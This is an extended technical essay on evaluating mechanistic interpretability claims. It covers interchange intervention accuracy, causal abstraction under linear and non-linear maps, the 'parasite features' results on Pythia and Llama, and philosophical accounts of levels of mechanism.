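Because IIA compares only outputs, it can be high for an algorithm whose internal steps are wrong. In the extreme case, if a network gives the same output whatever happens inside it, any algorithm that always gives that output gets a perfect score, regardless of its internal steps.

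A less extreme example is a network that tests whether a number lies between 5 and 10. Each of five units tests for the full range, and the network outputs yes if at least three of the units output yes. The proposed algorithm has five variables, each aligned with one unit. Two check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both. The algorithm outputs yes if at least four of the five checks succeed.

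Both give the right answer for every number, and swapping any one variable never changes either answer, so each variable has an IIA of 100 per cent. But suppose the base is 3, the source is 7, and both variables that check the lower limit are swapped. The algorithm's answer becomes yes, because four checks now succeed, while the network's answer is still no, because only two units output yes. Swapping several variables at once therefore reveals the mistake. The separate scores recommended above would also have given a warning, because no single swap was supposed to change the answer, so a network left untouched would have scored 100 per cent too.

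Another approach is to supply or learn a rule for translating activations into values, then check whether each variable in the algorithm follows from the ones immediately before it. This catches invented steps but can miss duplicated ones. Suppose a version of the shopping network computes the subtotal *x* + *y* twice and uses the average of the two copies. An algorithm that includes only the first copy passes the step-by-step check on ordinary runs, since the copies always agree. It fails an interchange test, because swapping that copy changes the total by only half as much as the algorithm predicts.

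Causal scrubbing, a related method, swaps activations only where the hypothesis implies that none of its variables will change, then checks whether the network's average performance stays the same. If the hypothesis is that every detail of the input matters, no swaps are allowed, so the hypothesis passes automatically. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, because the method compares averages.

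Both the five-check algorithm and the one that mentions a single copy would fail a test of full causal abstraction. Researchers usually settle for comparing outputs because this doesn't require a rule for translating the intermediate variables.

### What a score of 90 per cent means

An IIA of 90 per cent means that the prediction was correct for 90 per cent of the chosen swaps, and very different networks can produce that figure. It doesn't mean that the hypothesis has a 90 per cent chance of being true. It also doesn't mean that each swap has a 90 per cent chance of working, because repeating a swap in a network without randomness always gives the same result.

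The network might follow the algorithm on only some inputs. Suppose it does so on 90 per cent of them, and a swap is certain to work only if both the base and the source are among those inputs, which is true of 81 per cent of pairs. If half of the remaining swaps succeed by luck, the IIA is 90.5 per cent. To detect whether the network follows the algorithm on only some inputs, researchers can arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each base and a column for each source, and see whether the failures cluster. The 2021 study of BERT and the later work by Li and colleagues both looked for groups of inputs within which the swaps succeed.

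The algorithm might instead be slightly wrong everywhere, and a grid alone may not distinguish this from the first case. When unit 1 stands for B1, every failure involves the pair 0, 1. The hypothesis that the unit stores whether the pair is 1, 0 fits every swap, but from the grid one could also conclude that it stores equality on three quarters of inputs. The two hypotheses make the same predictions for the other three pairs, so only swaps involving 0, 1 can separate them. A cluster of failures is therefore a reason to write down a rival algorithm and test it on those failures.

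An almost correct algorithm can also get a very low score. For example, two programs might simulate a double pendulum with the same equations, but one keeps fewer decimal places. Tiny differences grow until the final positions are unrelated, even though each step was almost exactly right. Measuring the error of each step separately would show that the algorithm was nearly correct.

Third, the network might mix two processes on the same input. Suppose it outputs yes when a total is positive, and the total is 0.6 times one component's output plus 0.4 times another's. Each component outputs +1 or −1, and normally they agree. Swapping the first component can move the total from 1 to −0.2, which changes the answer, so the first component gets a perfect IIA. Swapping the second moves the total only to 0.2 and never changes the answer. If the first component outweighed the second on only 90 per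 cent of base inputs, it would score 90 per cent on the swaps that should change the answer.

To find such a mixture, researchers need to record how far the output moves as well as which answer the model gives. Here the first component accounts for 60 per cent of the full change and the second for 40. For one task, completing a sentence with the right person's name, the benchmark similarly measures the squared difference between the algorithm's prediction and the strength of the model's preference.

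Any explanation of the failures needs to be tested on new pairs, because a researcher with enough inputs to choose from can nearly always find some group on which the swaps happened to work.

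## How much freedom the mapping may have

Researchers can make an algorithm appear to fit a network by reporting only the inputs on which the swaps work. They can also do it by choosing a convenient map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, which gets easier as the map becomes more flexible. Philosophers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they asked which physical objects carry out which computations.

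### A rock that computes everything

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, changing once a second. A rock's physical state keeps changing slightly and never repeats exactly. We can define "A" as any state the rock was in during the first, third or fifth second, and "B" as any state from the second, fourth or sixth. Under this mapping, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. John Searle argued similarly that a wall runs a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's steps.

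If that were right, saying that a brain or a network carries out some algorithm would tell us nothing about it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's standard for implementation was too weak. Putnam's translation covers only what the rock actually did, whereas an implementation must also do the right thing in cases that didn't arise. The states of a real computation also have parts, such as memory cells, and Chalmers required a separate part of the physical system for each one. An object that meets both requirements is much harder to find. Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to cases that didn't arise. But an interpretability researcher can hardly do without it, since an interchange intervention is meant to find out what the network would do in such a case.

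Causal abstraction seems to meet both of Chalmers's requirements. Each variable has its own group of units or coordinates, and the swaps test what would happen if a variable had a different value. Even so, the test is safe from arguments like Putnam's only if something limits which maps are allowed.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Denis Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any reversible change of coordinates, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof relies on five assumptions:

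- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- From every layer, each possible answer is within reach. Some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer, with no tie.
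- The network is deep and wide enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfies the second one before training, if one ignores rounding. But the hand-built pair-equality network breaks the second assumption. Its first layer has the same activations for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no change of coordinates could make that layer hold the value of the first object.

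The proof constructs a map for each layer in turn. For a layer that holds some of the algorithm's variables, the main steps are:

1. Number all the states the layer can be in, whether an input or an earlier swap produced them.
2. Choose new coordinates so that every single coordinate contains a code for the layer's complete state.
3. Give each variable one coordinate, and leave at least one spare. The code identifies the input and any earlier swaps, so the translation rule can look these up and calculate the variable's value.
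4. Consider a swap that puts the source's code in one coordinate while the spare coordinate keeps the base's code. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map may still convert it into any activations at all.
5. Work out from the codes what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and convert the mixture into activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. There are so many such activations that every mixture can have its own, which keeps the map reversible.

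The small shop network from the discussion of distributed representations illustrates this. It calculates the charge by adding 2 for gift wrapping and 6 for express delivery. A rival algorithm first records whether the customer chose exactly one option. If so, it charges 2 for an order with gift wrapping and 6 for one without. Otherwise, it charges 8 with gift wrapping and 0 without. This always gives the right total, but it is a strange method, and the network doesn't work that way.

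When the base is an order with only gift wrapping and the source is an order with neither option, the swap leaves the rival algorithm with "exactly one option" false and "gift wrapping" true, so it charges 8. Under the construction, one coordinate then holds the code for "neither" and the other holds the code for "gift wrapping only". We define the map to convert this mixture into 0.02 for unit 1 and 1.42 for unit 2, which makes the network charge 8. We can treat the other eleven mixtures the same way. All 16 swaps then succeed, because we worked out the algorithm's answers ourselves and built them into the map.

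The match extends to the algorithm's intermediate variables, so comparing these as well as the outputs would not expose the trick. Measuring how far the swapped activations are from natural ones would not expose it either, because an order with both options naturally gives 0 and 1.41, almost the same as the values we chose. The proof assumes that an experimenter inserts only values that come from inputs or earlier swaps. If any number were allowed, nobody could list the layer's states in step 1.

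In their 2025 paper on implementation, Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments. Putnam's translation did not cover what the rock would have done in other circumstances, whereas this construction is correct for every permitted intervention.

### What flexible maps found in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and tested them on new examples. The simplest selects individual units. The next is a rotation, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). The most flexible is a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the space of activations as well as turn it.

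The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, using trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. With rotations, the scores for the relations within the pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With the flexible map, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. The drop had suggested that the network works out the two relations early and then combines them, but the results with the flexible map give no evidence for that order.

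Even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent for the algorithm that stores both relations.

A second experiment used language models and a task called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters by swapping half of the new coordinates in the middle layer.

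Only the trained models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task. Yet the flexible map aligned the algorithm with randomly initialised models of every size, at an IIA of essentially 100 per cent. It also aligned the algorithm with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, though with somewhat lower scores. The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. If a model gives the right name only after a swap, the map must be supplying much of the computation.

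The most worrying result comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The task involved three pairs of objects, and the answer was "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another checks the middle pair by itself, then checks whether either outer pair matches. Sutter and colleagues trained a separate network to follow each algorithm, with the algorithm's variables stored in the second layer.

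With rotations, the algorithm each network had learned fitted almost perfectly from that layer on, while the rival scored about 75 per cent in one network and 65 in the other. With the flexible map, the rival also fitted almost perfectly. So a near-perfect score under a flexible map doesn't show which algorithm a network learned, even when the network does the task and its algorithm is known.

For one algorithm for the two-pair task, which stores the identity of the first object, every map scored near 50 per cent, about what guessing would give. This seems to contradict the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. Among 1.28 million inputs, no two gave the same activations, which suggests that the information about the first object was still there. But the activations for inputs with the same relations lay very close together. In the third layer, the closest two were about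 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest two from inputs with different relations.

The map apparently wasn't powerful enough to separate them all. It scored no more than 55 per cent on the full set of examples it was trained on, but when it was trained on only 1,000, it scored over 99 per cent on them, presumably by memorising them. Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the maps are strikingly hard to learn. That is true for the first object, but the maps for the other algorithms were learnable.

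### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This blocks the trick in the shop network. Suppose the base again has only gift wrapping. If the source has only express delivery, both orders have exactly one option, so the swap should leave the charge at 2. Only one direction that affects the charge achieves this, and it gives the two options equal weight. But if we swap along that direction with a source that has neither option, the charge falls by 4 when it should rise by 6. Swapping both coordinates doesn't help either, since it gives the source's charge.

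Restricting the maps in this way assumes that networks store values along directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Selecting individual units makes the stronger assumption that each value has its own units. A good reason to expect linear storage is that the next layer can easily read a value that lies along a direction. Researchers have also used linear maps to find many variables, in tasks from arithmetic to recalling facts.

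Some small networks are known to store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat a list of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, so the same symbol at two positions used the same direction. Some apparent exceptions in language models are less clear. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle. Geiger and colleagues knew of no one who had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

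That is only partly reassuring, because researchers who search with linear maps will mostly find linear variables. If a network stores a variable in some other way, the test will wrongly suggest that the variable is absent. The restriction also doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features. I would still start with linear maps, but a low score counts against the algorithm only if there is some independent reason to expect linear storage.

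### Penalising complexity and testing on new inputs

Researchers could allow flexible maps but accept a more complicated one only if it improves the score enough. This assumes that a network's own way of storing a value is simpler than the maps that merely imitate it. The Pythia results give this assumption some support. In the model with 410 million parameters, a map made of an eight-layer reversible network fitted the algorithm at every stage of training, and even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, so their fit roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task. The simplest map that works is therefore more informative about the model than the best score.

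It is hard to decide how much complexity a given improvement justifies. Researchers argued about this for years when using probes, which are small classifiers that read information from activations. Some checked how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others measured how many bits it took to describe the probe and its errors. They never agreed on a standard, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set one for causal abstraction either. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends partial safeguards, such as giving each variable a separate group of components and changing several variables at once, but acknowledges that a sufficiently complicated map can still pass.

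Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs spares the researcher from deciding in advance what a natural map looks like. The researcher assumes instead that the network stores a variable the same way for new inputs as for old ones. The theorem's map is in effect a lookup table, so the theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs.

In the main experiment with language models, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer found an alignment in the random model. In the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100 per cent, and a rotation also did reasonably well.

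The strength of the test depends heavily on how unfamiliar the inputs are. The random networks that compared pairs of objects scored over 80 per cent on unseen test examples, but those examples came from the same source as the training data. So did the test examples for the rival algorithm that fitted networks trained to do something else. New examples of the same kind are therefore too weak a test, but nobody has shown that new kinds of input would always distinguish two algorithms in a network that does the task well.

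Geiger and colleagues also favour generalisation, but for a different reason. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under an unrestricted map, but they want a good explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. A map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help make such predictions.

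These remedies work best together. The Alpaca study restricted the map to rotations and tested it on new price limits, which gives much stronger evidence than a perfect score from a flexible map on the inputs used to fit it.

### Several algorithms in one small network

Limiting the mapping still doesn't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for an exhaustive search of the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then return true if either check succeeds.

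They tested two such algorithms by matching the variables with groups of units and trying different ways of dividing the activations into 0 and 1. Both algorithms had mappings with an IIA of 100 per cent, 159 in total.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

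They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting the units in them. In the "exclusive or" network, they found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

Under the theorem, every suitable algorithm fits, but only if the maps can rearrange activations arbitrarily. Méloux and colleagues used the network's own units, with no change of coordinates, and still found that several algorithms fitted, though not necessarily all. This is therefore a separate problem, and banning non-linear changes of coordinates would not solve it.

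Some of the 159 mappings are compatible with each other. A network can compute a value in one layer and pass it to the next, so two mappings that place the same algorithm in different locations may both be correct, although Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible explanations. It is more troubling that two different algorithms fit, because a researcher who tested only one would see a perfect score and might conclude that the network doesn't use the other.

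Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control the network's answers can use either algorithm. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Philosophers had already considered the possibility that one system implements more than one computation. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow a physical system to implement several complex automata at the same time.

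Identifying a single algorithm requires a further criterion, and simplicity alone wasn't enough in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues ask why we should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit. When they trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one function to four, then levelled off. Large language models perform far more than four tasks, which may leave fewer rival explanations, but they also have far more units in which to find them.

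## High accuracy from causally unrelated directions

Allowing only linear maps prevents the lookup-table trick, but a linear map can still combine two causally unrelated directions, as Denis Sutter, Qing Yao, Sasha Boguraev and colleagues show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a network's activations differ along one direction depending on some fact about the input, and moving them along a second direction changes the output, but the network never uses the first direction to set the second. If a map combines the two, a swap can carry the fact from the source into the output, and the network appears to use a variable that it doesn't have. The paper calls such a variable a parasite feature.

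### A neuron with no outgoing connections

Sutter, Yao and colleagues begin with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", and a direction in one of its layers influences that choice. They add a neuron to this layer whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the original.

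A nonsensical algorithm could put a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, giving "The woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't do this, but a researcher can make it appear to by swapping along the diagonal between the new neuron and the number direction.

For example, suppose the number coordinate is −0.5 after any singular subject, and the model writes "are" when that coordinate is positive.

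| Run | Gender neuron | Number coordinate | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base with the source's value along the diagonal | 0 | 0.5 | are |

Swapping the gender neuron alone would do nothing, because no later part of the model uses it. Swapping the number coordinate alone would also do nothing, because both values are −0.5. The diagonal swap works because it adds half the difference in gender to the number coordinate.

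The nonsensical algorithm fails for only one of the four combinations of base and source gender, when both subjects are feminine. In that case the swap changes nothing, and the model writes "is" as usual. The IIA is therefore 75 per cent, and the mistake can be seen from the model's ordinary answers alone. A parasite is much harder to notice when the algorithm and the network normally give the same answers.

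### When a linear map can join two directions

*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists for an algorithm with one yes-or-no variable whenever three conditions hold:

- Steering: pushing the activations far enough one way along some direction produces the answer that the algorithm gives when the variable is "yes". Pushing them far enough the other way produces the answer for "no".
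- Discrimination: along some direction, all the "yes" inputs lie on one side and all the "no" inputs on the other, with a gap between them.
- Separation: the gap is wide enough, compared with the spread within each group, for a single multiplying factor to work for every swap.

The third condition comes from how far a swap moves the activations along the steering direction:

shift = *k* × (source's reading − base's reading)

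A reading is a position along the discriminating direction, and whoever builds the map chooses *k*. The value of *k* must be large enough that every swap between the groups crosses the steering threshold, but small enough that a swap within a group, where the readings differ only slightly, never does. The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm's, since otherwise a swap within a group would leave a wrong answer in place. The two directions don't need to be related to meet these conditions, and can even be perpendicular.

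Rotations are less risky because a swap after a rotation reads and writes along the same direction. If the discriminating and steering directions are perpendicular, and the base and source start at the same point along the steering direction, *k* can't exceed one half. If the gender neuron took the values −0.1 and 0.1 instead, a rotation could move the number coordinate from −0.5 to at most −0.4, and the verb would stay singular. A less restricted linear map could use a *k* of 5 and move the coordinate to 0.5. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the two groups to be much further apart.

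The main experiments use maps only slightly freer than rotations. They rotate the whole layer, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, and then apply a further linear map to two of the new coordinates. The experimenter swaps the first of these two. The extra map lets the swap read along one direction and write along another, so the results give less reason to doubt studies that use rotations alone.

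### Nonsense agreement and the carry

In the first experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the nonsensical algorithm on Pythia-1b, a language model with no added neuron. Every subject was singular, so a plural verb was never correct. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. Because a sentence can continue in many grammatical ways, they measured how much a swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs.

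With the freer map, a subject's gender strongly affected the verb's number, most of all in layer 4. Rotations also had some effect, but less consistently. In a second model, Qwen2-1.5b, the best swaps shifted the odds by a factor of about 17 with the freer map and 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map reached about 12, so rotations may find parasites too. For comparison, the freer map shifted the odds by a factor of about 74 when the researchers trained it on real number agreement. Even a large shift doesn't necessarily make "are" the more likely word.

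Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so this parasite is harmless. The second experiment concerns a variable that researchers did propose, the carry in two-digit addition, from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of these sums right, but earlier attempts to find a carry variable in it with rotations had failed. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

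The freer map succeeded where rotations had failed, and it worked best in layer 20. This is poor evidence that Llama uses a carry of 10 that rotations were too limited to isolate, because the same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by other amounts. The researchers trained it for each amount from 1 to 9, and its accuracy was always at least 96.6 per cent. With an amount of 7, the swap above turns 91 into 84, but no sensible method of addition subtracts 7 when there is nothing to carry.

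Testing on new inputs helps less here than it did with highly flexible maps. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with food counting as negative and entertainment as positive. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, but swaps between topics still made the intended sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map carries over to new words because the model's activations distinguish food from entertainment, even though the model doesn't normally use that distinction to judge sentiment.

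### Where ordinary inputs lie

To tell parasites from real features, Sutter, Yao and colleagues mapped the plane formed by the two specially treated coordinates. For each point in the plane, they chose a random test prompt, moved its activations to that point and recorded how the output changed.

In the real subject-verb agreement task, prompts with singular subjects lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lie in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction that separates the prompts can therefore also be the one that changes the verb. Sums with and without a carry form two groups along one diagonal, but both groups lie where the answer doesn't change. Raising or lowering the answer by 10 requires moving along the other diagonal. The nonsense agreement task shows the same pattern.

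This is useful evidence, but it isn't a complete test. A parasite's two directions need not be perpendicular, and the paper has no general definition of "causally unrelated". It gives two signs as sufficient in most cases. One is that the directions concern unrelated facts, such as gender and verb number. The other is that moving along one direction leaves the threshold on the other unchanged. The first sign doesn't help with the carry, because carrying a one and adding 10 are related in arithmetic. The case against the carry feature therefore rests on the geometry, the experiments with other amounts and the effect of removing the plane. Even if the feature is a parasite, Llama may store a carry in some other form, such as a non-linear one.

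### The earlier dispute over dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described a special case, in which a swap combines a direction that later layers ignore with a dormant one that could change the output but doesn't vary on ordinary inputs. In their smallest example, an input *x* gives three units the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two units produces the source's output, although the signal normally travels through the third. They also found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47 per cent, but by only 13.5 per cent once they removed the part that later layers ignore. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s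 "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this check also rules out good explanations. In the small example, it removes 80 per cent of the effect of swapping the third unit, which does carry the signal. They added that the GPT-2 swap changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. Both objections are sound, but neither applies to the carry feature, because its swaps succeed and the argument against it doesn't depend on whether later layers ignore one of its directions.

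Wu and colleagues also doubted that such cases are common in practice. Liu and Chen have since shown that DAS readily uses a hidden pathway if one exists. They ran it on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that pushed single neurons out of their normal range, and 81 to 100 per cent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In the modified GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share from nearly all to under 5 per cent. Such successes were rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, so the results are stronger evidence that DAS can mislead researchers than that it often has.

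### The inhibition experiment

Matched interlevel experiments, the criterion of Craver and colleagues, require a test that IIA leaves out. Applied to the plane that the map found in Llama, the three experiments give:

| Experiment | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | sums with and without a carry have different values in the plane | passes |
| Stimulation | inserting a value from another sum changes the answer by 10 | passes |
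| Inhibition | removing the plane leaves nearly every answer unchanged | fails |

The causally unrelated direction would have passed Craver's 2007 criterion, mutual manipulability. The bottom-up half of that criterion requires only that some change to the part changes the behaviour, and swapping values along the direction does so. But neuroscientists were removing or silencing parts to see whether a behaviour survived long before anyone measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and the 2021 criterion makes this test a separate requirement.

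In the inhibition experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted the two-dimensional plane from layer 20 and let the rest of the network run. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random planes instead gave an average of 99.12 per cent over ten trials, with a variation of about 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than random deletion would explain, so the plane may have some effect. But if Llama stored the carry only there, the network without the plane could no longer distinguish sums that need a carry from those that don't. It could then do no better than ignore carrying, which would give about 55 per cent accuracy if all digits are equally common, because 45 per cent of sums need a carry.

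One objection is that another part of the network may have taken over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, another made up for it. The objection is also consistent with the successful swaps, because a backup might respond to a missing value but not to a wrong one. *Parasite Features* acknowledges that a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the network doesn't use the plane.

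The strength of the objection depends on how completely networks repair themselves. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, they did this over a million tokens. They measured repair by comparing the actual drop in the correct word's score with the drop expected from the head's direct contribution. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes overshooting. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from a routine step that rescales the activations, not from a backup component.

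For compensation to explain the carry result, the repair would have to raise accuracy from about 55 per cent to nearly 99. That seems unlikely given what Rushing and Nanda found, but their data don't rule it out, since a few heads seemed almost fully repaired. Accuracy is also a crude measure, because even a partial repair can preserve it if the correct total still scores slightly higher than the alternatives. A better test would measure how much Llama's preference for 91 over 81 shrinks when the plane is removed. Researchers could also remove likely backups at the same time. McGrath and colleagues found that disabling a layer affects only a small number of later ones, which should narrow the search. In any case, compensation doesn't explain why the same kind of map can make the carry change the answer by 7.

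The inhibition experiment can also wrongly make a parasite look like a real component. In the thought experiment about gender, the plane includes the direction that the model uses for verb number. Removing the plane therefore disrupts the choice of verb, and the parasite passes all three experiments. Testing each direction separately avoids this mistake. Removing the gender neuron, which responds to the subject's gender, changes nothing, and the number direction affects the verb but doesn't respond to gender.

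The result also depends on whether one removes the whole plane or only the diagonal used for the swap. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, an input of 1 gives activations of 1, 0 and 1 and an output of 1. Removing the diagonal of the first two units changes the activations to 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the output falls to 0. This happens because the removal activates the dormant second unit, which makes the diagonal look essential when it isn't. Removing both units leaves the output at 1.

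## Levels of mechanism and levels of abstraction

If an alignment passes the inhibition experiment and every swap, researchers would say that the algorithm describes the network at a higher level. Biologists also say that a heart is at a higher level than its muscle cells, but they mean that the cells are parts of the heart. Units 1 and 2 of the pair-equality network aren't obviously parts of an algorithm. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn that people easily confuse different kinds of level, and that what holds for one kind need not hold for another.

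### Parts, descriptions and realisation

Craver's *Levels* defines levels of mechanism by combining parthood with constitutive relevance. One activity is at a lower level than another if the first is a component of the second. For example, when a rat learns its way through a maze, its hippocampus builds a map of the maze. Changes in the connections between hippocampal cells help store the map, and certain receptor molecules help produce those changes. The receptors are therefore at a lower level than the map-making, which is at a lower level than the rat's learning.

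These levels apply only within one mechanism. The hippocampal cells are not at a lower level than the rat's kidneys, because they contribute nothing to what the kidneys do. The layers of a neural network are what Craver calls levels of processing, not levels of mechanism, because activity in an early layer causes activity in a later one.

Levels of abstraction are descriptions of one thing in more or less detail. In the best-known scheme, the vision scientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three ways to analyse a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, notes that psychology textbooks call them content, form and medium, and considers the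 scheme promising but misleading. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* objects that Marr in effect recognised only two levels of explanation, the cognitive and the neural, although brains and computers contain many levels of mechanism. Descriptions can also have more than three levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training networks. The Adam algorithm is a more specific version of it, and a program that uses Adam is more specific still, because it must specify details such as the size of each training step.

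Realisation is the relation between a property and whatever underlies it. The movements of all the heart's chambers together realise the heartbeat, so the heartbeat can't change unless some of those movements change. The movement of a single chamber is only a component of the heartbeat, which could change while that chamber moved as before.

A mechanical adding machine shows all three relations. Suppose it has a row of numbered wheels and a lever that turns the next wheel by one digit whenever a wheel passes nine.

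| Relation | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Level of mechanism | the machine's adding | the lever's turning the next wheel |
| Level of abstraction | "it adds two numbers" | "it adds column by column and carries" |
| Realisation | the total's being 42 | the positions of all the wheels |

An engineer could remove the lever from the machine, but not the column-by-column procedure, because the procedure describes what the whole machine does. The positions of all the wheels determine the total, but the movement of the lever alone doesn't.

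Craver treats Marr's levels as levels of realisation, in which the hardware realises the algorithm and the algorithm, in the right context, realises the computation. The context matters because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so the adding machine multiplies if its user enters logarithms. Every part works as before, but the machine computes something different. Realisation and abstraction tend to go together because the properties in a detailed description usually realise those in a coarser one.

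### What each step of an abstraction does

In their general paper on causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues break any alignment down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. These three operations relate to levels in different ways.

Merging units 1 and 2 into B1 resembles grouping parts into a larger part. Biologists also group parts this way, sometimes across obvious boundaries. Craver's example is the synapse, which consists of the end of one nerve cell, a patch of another and the gap between them. Biologists treat it as a unit because of what these pieces do together.

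The comparison isn't perfect, because the pieces of a synapse act on one another and units 1 and 2 don't. The rest of the network receives only their sum, so swapping the two units' outgoing connections would change nothing. Craver calls a property an aggregate if it is just the sum of its parts' contributions and doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. By that standard, d₁, the sum the network uses to determine whether the first pair is equal, is closer to an aggregate than to the activity of a small mechanism. It is still a level of organisation in Craver's sense, because the two units together detect both kinds of unequal pair and neither can do so alone.

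Merging values makes the description coarser but doesn't group anything. Treating (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value leaves the two units as they were, much as a doctor who writes "heart beating" instead of "72 beats a minute" is describing the same heart in less detail.

A coarser description can still be wrong, as one of the paper's examples shows. In it, a network finds the larger of two positive numbers. The hidden units compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the output is half their total. For 2 and 5, the units hold 0, 3 and 7, so the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop the third unit and merge the other two into one variable that records only whether the first number is larger. The resulting algorithm checks which number is larger and outputs it.

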